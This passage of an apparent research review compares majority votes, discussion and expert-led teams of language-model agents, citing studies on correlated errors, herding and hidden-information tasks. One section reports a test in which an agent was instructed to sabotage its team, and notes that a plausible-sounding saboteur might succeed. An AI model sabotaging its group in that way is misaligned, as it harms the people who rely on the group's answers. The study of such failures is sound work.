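*Odds Law* proves that, in general, the effect of correlation depends on whether shared influences ever push voters below chance. If they never do, correlation only slows the gain in accuracy from adding voters. If they do on some questions, adding voters makes the group more confident in the wrong answers to those questions. A best member with 85% accuracy would lose to a large enough vote in the first case but beat any large vote in the second.

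Correlation also affects how large a majority a group should require. A panel of models that approves computer code, for instance, might do more damage by accepting a bad change than by rejecting a good one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of correlated errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and used it to choose voting thresholds when one mistake is more harmful than the other. The best threshold can differ from the best one for independent voters.

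### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models gave the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards. On Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, run by the company HuggingFace, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

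More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different developers give the same answer on about 60% of the questions both get wrong. The figure is about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a developer adds 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, and sharing a basic architecture adds about 8 on HuggingFace. Choosing models from different companies therefore helps somewhat, but the best models often give the same wrong answers even when they come from different companies.

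Random choice is a low baseline, though, because test writers usually try to include a tempting wrong answer. If 70% of those who miss a question choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the third, then two people answering independently will agree on 54% of the questions they both miss. Some of the agreement between models probably arises this way. The cause makes no difference to a vote, since a wrong answer wins whenever it gets the most votes.

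Models that agree on a "wrong" answer may be right if the answer key is faulty. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 medical questions and found 107 that all twelve missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, checked the answer keys and judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. That number is uncertain, because an AI checker may make the same mistakes as the twelve models. But if many of the keys are faulty, that would help explain why better models seem to make more similar mistakes, since they would be agreeing on right answers that the keys mark wrong.

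#### Three forecasters

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured correlation in a way that fits the formula for averages. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlations between the three pairs of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77, and Spiro describes the models as, in effect, "a single oracle with noise".

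This overstates how similar the models' judgments are. Every forecaster's error depends partly on the event's outcome, which none of them could have known. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and several forecasters estimate that chance with independent errors of about 15 percentage points. If the event happens, their forecasts will all be about 50 points too low, and if it doesn't, about 50 points too high. Their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.92, even though their errors in estimating the chance are independent.

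The Metaculus community's forecasts allow a rough correction for error that nobody could have avoided. Their average squared error was 0.084, while the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183 (lower is better). If all of the community's error was unavoidable, the models' remaining errors correlate at about 0.5, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters instead of 1.18. The correction is crude, partly because the models had probably learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as ones where this was likely, but leaving them out barely changed the correlations.

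Spiro compares the models with people, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research on different questions, so it may reflect a different amount of shared luck.

Even with a correlation of 0.77, an equal average of the three forecasts would have beaten the best model. Its squared error would have been about 0.150, calculated from the scores, biases and correlations that Spiro reports, while the best model, Claude, scored 0.161. Averaging helps here because the three models are about equally good, so none of them makes the average much worse. The average would still have been far less accurate than the human community.

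#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the gap between the vote and the best member is much larger. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, without access to the internet. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of them and a majority vote of all fifteen on 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (If questions that only one model missed count towards this average, they push it up, since a single model always agrees with itself.)

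Shared mistakes clearly hurt the vote. The fifteen models had an average accuracy of 74.6%, and a majority vote of fifteen independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. Giving all fifteen equal weight is also a poor way to combine their votes. The weakest model was right on only 57.7% of the questions. By the formula for two options, which roughly applies when most of the wrong votes go to one option, its vote should have a weight of 0.31 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's a weight of 2.25. Even so, the equal vote did better than eleven of the fifteen models.

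The top three models scored 90.5%, 86.9% and 85.9%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would be right about 96% of the time. Their errors are correlated, and we don't know how much of that gain would remain, because Manrique and colleagues tested only the equal vote of all fifteen models. Their conclusion that "no unsupervised aggregation rule" can recover the right answers therefore goes further than their evidence.

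They also write that the models collectively "know" the answer to nearly every question. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this does not show knowledge, since fifteen models guessing at random among four options would reach 98.7%. Some of the hardest questions were also poor tests of knowledge: two referred to a document that the models never received, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

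Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested how much the question format matters. When a large pool of models answered graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, there was almost always at least one model with the right answer. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and had the models write their own answers, all the models failed on the same 10. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, which have no options to guess from, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%.

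A statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on only 2.1% of the mathematics problems. Chen proves that, for three or more models, individual accuracies and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine this rate, so a developer has to measure the at-least-one-correct bound directly.

#### Nine judges

Models might fail together because some questions are hard for everybody. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate this explanation from the other one. Nine models from seven developers judged pairs of short texts, deciding, for example, whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, so Kohli could measure its difficulty by how much they disagreed.

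On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters by the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$. Independent voters with the same error rates on easy, medium and hard pairs would have reached 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual vote reached 72%, and differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of that shortfall. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. Applying the margin formula to a unanimous panel would therefore greatly overstate the panel's reliability.

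People disagree on many of the pairs in these sets, and the answer counted as correct is the most popular human label. The models may sometimes share a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. Kohli also reports that a panel of ten people is worth four to six independent voters. That estimate comes from drawing labels at random from each pair's distribution, which leaves out anything that particular people have in common. So there is good evidence that models are too much alike, but weaker evidence that people are much less alike.

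### Votes compared with their best members

The tests of equal votes so far look like this, with accuracy in percent:

| Test | Members | Vote | Best member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Medical exams (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | 12 | 88.0 | 88.3 |
| Text pairs, main set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Text pairs, image captions (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
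| Choosing the better explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |

The differences on the medical exams and on Kohli's main set are small enough to be due to chance. In the other three rows, the best member clearly beats the vote. Chen also found that an equal vote scored below the group's best member, by an average of 10 points on a hard test and 2 points on an easy one, across all 455 groups of three that can be formed from fifteen models. Most of these groups combine models of quite different quality, so they resemble the voters at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9.

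These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the vote, because the researchers picked the best member after marking the answers. A user who doesn't know which model is best can't follow it, and may reasonably prefer a vote that beats most of its members. That argument mostly disappears if the user has reliable test results for each model.

Choosing the voters after marking the answers gives the vote the same advantage. Nananukul and Kejriwal tried every possible committee drawn from their twelve models. The best committee had four members and scored 89.4%, 1.1 points above the best single model, at about three times the cost. No committee drawn from the six smaller models beat the best model among those six.

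*BioEVAL* (2026) reports a similar search on 359 bioengineering questions, in which the best committee of five scored 92.5% and the best single model scored 90.0%. The winning committee included a very small model, Qwen-3.5-0.8B. That model may have been right on questions that stronger models got wrong, but a search through that many committees will also find some that scored well by luck. The gain was about nine questions, and the researchers treat it as an upper limit.

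Small models of similar quality sometimes gain from an ordinary vote. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), a group of three small models averaged 78.9% on medical questions, compared with 77.7% for the best individual model.

### What mixing different models recovers

If voting helps most when members are equally good, the obvious group is several copies of the best model, whose answers will sometimes differ. A mixed group therefore has to beat a vote among repeated runs of its best member.

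Chen ran this comparison with six models whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 86.5%. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between runs of the best model and 0.42 between different models. By the formula, three runs of the best model are worth 1.15 independent voters, and three different models are worth 1.63. With three answers each, the mixed group beat the repeated runs by 2.7 points on average. The gain ranged from 1 to 5 points across the sixty ways Chen divided the data. On mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more alike, the gain fell to 2 points and could have been due to chance.

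*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2 diverse agents can match or exceed 16 identical ones. The study used three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven tests. The diverse agents ran on different models and had different personas, which are instructions such as "You are a careful logician". Voting groups of 2 diverse agents scored 67.7%, compared with 65.3% for 16 identical agents.

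The figure for identical agents is an average over the three models, however. It shows that a diverse pair can beat sixteen copies of a typical model, not sixteen copies of the best one. Yang and colleagues publish separate results for each model on one of the seven tests, a set of logic questions. From these one can compare a vote of mixed models with a vote of the best single model, using the same number of agents:

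| Agents | Best single model, no personas | Mixed models, no personas | Best single model, personas | Mixed models, personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 48.4 |
| 4 | 42.9 | 47.6 | 54.0 | 52.4 |
| 8 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 55.6 |
| 12 | 44.4 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| 16 | 44.4 | 50.0 | 54.8 | 54.0 |

Without personas, mixing models raised scores by 0 to 5.6 points. With personas, it raised them by at most 4 points and twice lowered them slightly. Each difference amounts to only a few questions, so at most the results suggest that mixing probably helps by a few points when the models are about equally good. Sixteen copies of Llama with personas did better than two diverse agents on this test.

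Personas seem to help more than mixing does in this table, but it isn't clear that they do so by making errors more diverse. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini on the same questions, and it scored 0% with two identical agents and 36% once the agents had personas. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would score far above 0%, so the identical agents probably failed for a reason other than similar errors, such as answering in the wrong format, and the persona instructions fixed it.

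Agents can also word their reasoning differently and still make the same errors. Yang and colleagues developed a measure of diversity, $K^*$, that requires no answer key. They convert each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then estimate how many separate directions those lists point in. If all the agents write nearly the same thing, $K^*$ is close to 1. On a set of school science questions, giving the agents personas raised $K^*$ from 1.20 to 1.35 and accuracy by 0.2 points. Using different models raised $K^*$ only to 1.25, but accuracy rose by 2.5 points. Across their experiments, variety among the correct lines of reasoning predicted accuracy much better than overall variety did, but measuring it requires an answer key.

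Kohli also found that new prompts helped little. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels left the nine judges worth about 2.2 votes, and asking them to reason step by step lowered this to 1.9. All nine judges received the same new prompt, so these tests do not rule out gains from giving each judge a different one. Keeping only the best judge from each developer also left 1.9 votes, because the best judges failed on the same pairs. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the vote's accuracy on the main set from 72.0% to 72.2%.

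Giving models different input may help a vote more than wording the question differently. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers that used the same model but received different input identified which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of them alone. Giving agents different tools could in principle help too, since an agent that runs a calculation and one that searches for a source are likely to make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues count tools as a source of diversity, but they varied only models and personas in their experiments.

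A developer can also choose models that complement each other. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, built groups by repeatedly adding the model that contributed the most new information about the right answer. On medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, this did better than the other selection methods they tried with the same number of queries. A slightly worse model that fails on different questions can be a better addition than another copy of the best model. The method needs a set of questions with known answers, and works only if future questions are similar.

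With such records, one could also send each question to the model most likely to get it right instead of voting. Human groups do this when they know who is good at what. On Chen's hard test, perfect choices would have raised accuracy from 85% to 97%, and on the easier mix of tests from 92% to 97%. Chen trained several programs to choose models on the easier mix, but the best achieved only about 9% of the possible gain, too little to distinguish from none. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, but it sent every question to the model with the best overall score.

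## Does discussion between agents improve on a vote?

Discussion lets agents share facts and reasons as well as answers, so it might correct mistakes that a vote cannot. Among copies of one model, discussion usually improves little on a vote, and sometimes makes the results worse. It tends to beat a vote when the agents differ in ability or hold different information, but the group still usually does worse than its best member, or than a single agent with all the information.

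### How a discussion works

Most experiments follow a procedure that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' latest answers, with their reasoning, and revises its own.
3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A majority vote among the last answers decides.

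Researchers call this "multi-agent debate", although nobody assigns the agents opposite sides. (Debate before a judge, in which they do argue opposite sides, is a different procedure with a different purpose.)

Du and colleagues reported that discussion beat both a single agent and a vote, and many researchers then built more elaborate versions of it. Smit and colleagues raised the first systematic doubts in *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2024). They found that discussion did no better than advanced ways of prompting a single agent and that its results depended heavily on the settings.

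A vote on the agents' first answers, before any discussion, serves as a control. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used this control in *Debate or Vote* to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having several agents. They tested groups of five identical agents on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives average accuracy in percent when every agent read every other agent's answers.

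| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after 2 rounds of discussion | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after 3 rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Vote after 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The vote on first answers scored higher than discussion, even though two rounds of discussion use fifteen answers and the vote uses five. Groups in which a central agent merged the answers did worse than a single agent. The gap between the vote and discussion was smaller with larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics problems and the best discussion scored 94.0%.

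The results behind these averages differ by subject. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote's whole advantage comes from the two sets of calculation problems. The vote scored 99% on plain arithmetic, compared with 76% after two rounds of discussion. On the other five sets, discussion averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, however, the vote was slightly ahead on those five sets.

Du and colleagues may have found the opposite partly because of how they extracted answers from the agents' text. When Choi and colleagues applied the older extraction method to the school mathematics problems, discussion beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote beat discussion by 94.0% to 88.7%. The older method had marked many right answers wrong, apparently more often before discussion than after it.

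### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat each agent as holding a certain amount of weight on each possible answer. Let $a$ be an agent's weight on the right answer and $A$ its total weight, so that it answers correctly with probability $p = a/A$. In each round it reads $n$ answers, its own included, and adds one unit of weight to an answer each time it sees it. If $c$ of the $n$ answers are right, the new probability is

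$$p' = \frac{a + c}{A + n}$$

Now suppose that the agents whose answers it reads are also right with probability $p$, on average. Then the expected value of $c$ is $np$, and since $a = pA$, the expected value of $p'$ is

$$\frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p$$

The agent is as likely to be talked out of the right answer as into it. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

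For example, suppose five identical agents each start with 3 units of weight on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. If all five answer correctly, that chance rises to 80% in the next round, and if none does, it falls to 30%. The average over all possible outcomes is still 60%.

The theorem concerns individual agents, but it may also help explain why a vote after discussion can be worse than one before it. After discussion, the five agents have read the same answers, so their errors are correlated. In this example, a vote is right 68.3% of the time before discussion and 66.7% of the time after one round.

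In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy changed most in the first round of discussion, then stayed nearly flat through the fifth on most question sets. Qwen agents answered 81% of arithmetic questions correctly when working alone, but only 54% after one round of discussion. On school mathematics problems, they fell from 87% to 77%. Losses that large would not occur if discussion left expected accuracy unchanged, so it seems to have done harm on these problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, likewise report that discussion among copies of one model often does worse on hard tests than one copy working alone.

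The argument depends mostly on the assumption that agents count answers without judging them. A right answer with a clear proof then counts no more than a wrong one with a bad argument. If agents can tell the difference, discussion should help. If a right answer counted as two units in the example above, the probability would rise from 60% to 69% in a typical round, with three right answers and two wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) similarly proves that expected correctness rises with discussion if agents state how confident they are and tend to be more confident when they are right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which discussion beats the vote. The two theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions.

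Choi and colleagues tried to bias discussion toward correct answers. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer, accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a vote with no discussion. Their best method without the key had agents favor the previous round's majority. That raised accuracy after two rounds to 76.3%, slightly below the vote.

### Teams with an expert

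Identical agents have no expert to learn from, but Pappu and colleagues studied teams in which one member knew more than the others. Four agents answered privately, stated their answers to the group in random order, and talked for four rounds, with every agent speaking in each round. Each then gave a final answer in private, and the majority answer became the team's answer. Nobody assigned the agents roles or told them how to reach agreement.

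#### Survival rankings

Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In two of them, the team ranked fifteen items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a yacht fire at sea. In the third, a hidden profile, it ranked four candidates for student president. The researchers gave one agent the experts' reasoning in the first two tasks and all of the hidden facts about the candidates in the third. A ranking's error is the total number of places its items are from their correct positions. Random rankings have an average error of about 75 for fifteen items and 5 for four.

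| Average error (lower is better) | Moon | Sea | President |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert alone | 15.0 | 21.4 | 2.6 |
| Team not told who the expert is | 25.1 | 31.8 | 6.1 |
| Team told who the expert is | 25.4 | 30.6 | 4.6 |
| Team of four experts | 16.2 | 19.1 | 1.8 |

Teams with one expert did much worse than the expert alone. On the president task, teams that did not know who the expert was did worse than random, because the facts known to every agent favored the wrong candidate. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, so the discussion itself introduced few errors, and the trouble came from mixing an expert with agents who knew less.

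Pappu and colleagues tested how much of the loss disappeared when they told the team who the expert was. They attribute that part to failure to identify the expert, and the rest to failure to use what the expert knows. On the moon task, naming the expert made no difference, although the agents had instructions to adopt the expert's complete ranking and change it only for a clear reason. On the president task, naming the expert removed about 40% of the loss. Failure to use expertise was the larger problem on all three tasks, and failure to identify the expert mattered only on the president task.

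The researchers also divided the knowledge among the agents, so that each was an expert on some of the items. The teams again did much worse than a single agent with all the information, with one exception. On the president task, teams that were told who knew about which candidate had an average error of 3.8, compared with 2.6 for the fully informed agent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

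#### Compromise and deference

To find out what went wrong, Pappu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, classify the turns of about thirty conversations per task. The labels covered four behaviors: other agents deferring to the expert, other agents proposing a compromise, the expert holding firm, and the expert giving way. Two people checked a sample of fifty conversations and agreed with 94% of the model's labels.

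In one conversation on the moon task, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits regulate temperature. Another agent called these points valid but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. This moves the ranking away from the right one, although such a compromise may be reasonable between people who want different things.

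On the moon and president tasks, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), as did teams whose expert gave way more often (0.58 and 0.61). Teams that deferred more fell less far behind (−0.44 and −0.68). On the sea task, none of the correlations was statistically significant. Nobody varied the amount of compromise experimentally, so the correlations with compromise may partly reflect how far from the expert the other members started. A team that starts further away has more to compromise about, and would probably end up further away in any case.

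A stronger instruction did help. Pappu and colleagues ran an automatic search for better prompts, which found one telling the agents to copy the expert's ranking exactly unless they met a very high bar for changing it. The group's error on the moon task fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone in the same test. This closed two thirds of the gap between the group and the expert, though mainly by suppressing the discussion.

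Pappu and colleagues suggest that agents compromise because developers train models to be agreeable. They say they have not tested this, which would require a comparison with models that lack such training. They also say that human teams match their expert once they know who it is, but this claim rests on older studies, and their own experiment included no human group. The agents in the ranking tasks were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024, and newer models might make better or worse use of an expert.

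#### Larger teams and a saboteur

Teams of eight fell further behind the expert than teams of four or two. The correlation between size and loss ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 across the three tasks. Every team had one expert, who had half the votes in a team of two and an eighth in a team of eight. Because the larger teams added only members who knew less, we can't tell from this result whether large teams of equally able agents lose more than small ones.

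Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. In another test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The teams' results hardly suffered. The researchers suggest that teams dilute a saboteur's advice just as they dilute an expert's. But they ran only three trials per condition, and a reversed ranking is a crude form of sabotage. An agent that argued for one harmful change with plausible reasons might well succeed.

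#### Five benchmarks

The other half of the study used 100 problems from each of five standard tests, with a different team of four models for each test. Members of the same team often scored very differently. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5 scored 29% and its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15%.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | GPQA Diamond (science) | SimpleQA (short facts) | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
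| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote without discussion | 83 | 73 | 44 | 14 | 61 |
| Discussion as in Du and colleagues | 87 | 80 | 48 | 26 | 70 |
| Free discussion | 86 | 76 | 51 | 28 | 63 |
| Best member | 86.5 | 78 | 52 | 29 | 73.5 |
| Free discussion, expert named | 86 | 83 | 60 | 36 | 75 |
| At least one right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues emphasize that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the at-least-one-correct bound. These gaps are for teams that did not know who the expert was, although the paper's abstract says that teams lose this much even when they do know. Teams that knew had gaps of 3.7% to 24.2%.

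The teams look much better when compared with their best member. When they did not know who the expert was, they scored at most 2 points below that member on four tests and 10.5 points below on MATH-500. With 100 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the four small differences could easily be chance. The loss on MATH-500 is probably real. In that team, three of the four members were far weaker than the fourth, and all four were old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

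Teams that knew who the expert was beat their best member on four of the five tests, by 1.5 to 8 points. A user could not reproduce this, because the researchers chose the expert separately for each problem using the answer key. Whenever at least one member had the right answer before the discussion, they named one of those members as the expert. One prompt described the expert's initial answer as "known to be correct". A team that always copied its expert would have reached the at-least-one-correct bound, so it is more surprising that the teams still lost 11.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam by arguing with an agent that was right.

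Pappu and colleagues say little about how discussion compares with voting, but in the table both kinds of discussion beat the plain vote on all five tests, without any hint about the expert. Averaged over the tests, the vote scored 55.0%, free discussion 60.8% and the best member 63.8%. This is nearly the opposite of what Choi and colleagues found, probably because these members were unequal in ability. A plain vote gives GPT-5 no more weight than a teammate that is right half as often, but in a discussion GPT-5 can persuade the others with its arguments.

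Extra computation may account for some of discussion's gain over the vote. In a free discussion each agent writes seven times, for a total of 28 messages, while the vote uses four. Nobody compared the discussion with 28 runs of the best member, and a single run of that member already did slightly better than the discussion. Discussion therefore looks like a reasonable choice only for someone who has several models and doesn't know which is best.

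### Information that no single agent has

When each agent holds a different part of the evidence, a vote is nearly useless and the agents have to talk. The natural comparison is between the group and one agent that has all the evidence.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a collection of 65 hidden-profile tasks called HiddenBench. In one of them, four agents must decide where to evacuate people: to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill. All of them know that hotels in West City have supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one thing that the others don't:

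- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

None of these facts means much alone, but the first two together imply that the bridge will flood, and the last two imply that the tunnel is probably blocked. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

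Across all tasks, fifteen models averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Before discussion, only 8% to 22% of agents chose correctly, depending on the model, so a vote at that point would nearly always have been wrong. Discussion beat the vote here too, but recovered only a small part of the group's combined knowledge.

People also had trouble with these tasks. On three of them, human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people with all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 0.8% before discussion and 23.3% after it, compared with 73.3% with all the facts. Measured against the scores with all the facts, discussion gave people about half of the possible gain and GPT-4.1 about a third.

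Li and colleagues found that the agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they failed to ask what others might know and settled early on the option that the shared facts favored. Larger groups did worse, and a model's own reasoning ability did not reliably predict how well its groups did. A simple structured procedure for communicating helped substantially.

The gap is large partly because of how Li and colleagues selected the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65, and the researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 got it right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with some of them. They also didn't tell the agents that their information differed. Pappu and colleagues told some of their teams which agent knew about which candidate, and those teams came close to the fully informed agent. Agents may pool information much better if they know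 that their information differs.

Agents also need to understand one another. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two copies of the same model each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies had to agree on every move. As a control, a single agent received both partial maps, so any further drop in performance when two agents worked together had to come from the collaboration.

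Nearly all the models did clearly worse in pairs than alone, including many that solved the mazes almost perfectly alone. The loss was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones, such as GPT-5-nano. Some failures were very simple. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, one gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. Neither noticed, because the start and the goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which are the same in either order. OpenAI's o3 did better partly because its first message defined a coordinate system and stated where the path began.

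The opening messages matter so much that Davidson and colleagues recovered much of the loss by having a stronger model write the first few turns before a weaker one took over. This is encouraging because a developer can also set a common format in advance. The maze experiment deliberately left the format open to imitate agents from different companies that meet without prior arrangement.

### Herding

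Reading other agents' answers may also lead agents to follow the crowd instead of adding what they know. Economists call this herding, and in 1992 they showed how it can mislead a group even if all its members are rational.

Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and sees all the earlier answers. Once one answer leads by two, the next agent should choose it whatever its own clue suggests, because two clues outweigh one. Every later agent is in the same position, so their clues never affect the group's answer. However large the group is, it is right only 84.5% of the time, which is how often a two-vote lead among independent voters is right. If the same agents voted without seeing each other's answers, the majority in a large group would almost always be right.

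*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab, a well-known experiment on how songs become hits. Large populations of agents recommended unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how many recommendations each song already had. When agents could see the counts, their recommendations concentrated on a few songs. Which songs became popular was unpredictable, and had less and less to do with their appeal to agents who had not seen the counts. The agents herded far more than people generally do, and were less able to correct themselves.

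Hansen and Lee found the opposite in a 2025 experiment that *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarizes. They had language models play a herding game that finance professionals had played earlier. The models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in at most 9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'. Models instructed to maximize profit did begin to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable.

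The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the finance game, each agent has a clue and can reason about how much it is worth. An agent judging an unfamiliar song has little information besides the counts. ScienceAlert describes a similar experiment with ten models and two arbitrary options, in which most models tended to adopt the more popular one, although nobody had asked them to agree. Following the majority isn't a mistake if the options are equally good. Models also differ in how readily they conform. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that most open models reached agreement less often than people do, whereas ChatGPT 5.6-sol followed the majority more strictly.

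Groups can also end up with an outcome that their members would not have chosen. NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which randomly paired agents were rewarded for picking the same word. Some populations settled on the word that their members individually disfavored. Outcomes were more predictable in larger populations, but the size at which they became practically certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A test with a handful of agents may therefore not predict what thousands will do. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) similarly found that following the majority could keep a population holding a harmful opinion even though its members were well-behaved individually.

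Agents can follow a perceived majority without seeing a vote. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), nine models made private judgments and then read ambiguous public comments. Agents that had been right privately sometimes switched to what they thought was the group's view, even when most of the group had privately agreed with them. Showing everyone the private judgments often corrected this. This is a good reason to record the first answers before any discussion, which takes no extra work because the standard procedure already collects them.

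### When is discussion worth it?

Discussion can only improve on a vote by changing its outcome, so it matters how often the vote was already right. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for 5,700 groups of three small open models. The groups worked on versions of the Wason task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. An agent's score is the share of cards it correctly turns over or leaves alone.

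| Agents fully right at the start | Number of groups | Change in average score after discussion (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,771 | +10 to +18 |
| One | 1,487 | +10 to +12 |
| Two | 899 | −2 |
| Three | 543 | −11 |

The ranges depend on how many different answers the group started with. Discussion helped when most of the agents were wrong and did harm when most were right, which is when a vote would have succeeded. Some of this would happen even without any real exchange, because a group of three agents who all start with the right answer can only get worse. Still, a group is not reasoning very well if all its agents start with the right answer and abandon it after discussion.

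Holding a discussion only when the first answers differ would have lowered the average score on this task, compared with always holding one. Of the 1,785 groups that started out unanimous, 1,242 were wrong, and discussion raised the average score across all 1,785 by nearly 4 points. On an easier test, where unanimous groups are usually right, the same rule would save money and prevent some mistakes. A developer can find out which situation applies only by testing on questions with known answers.

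Tak and colleagues also compared the models with 500 human group chats on the same kind of puzzle. Discussion beat the average member in 64% of the human groups and 30% to 60% of the AI groups, depending on the models. It beat the best initial member in 18% of the human groups and 7% to 50% of the AI groups. The AI groups followed majorities more, shared less of what only one member had noticed, and settled on an answer sooner. When only one member had the right answer, it survived mainly if that member repeated it early. Remedies from research on human groups, such as revealing everyone's first answer, helped only modestly.

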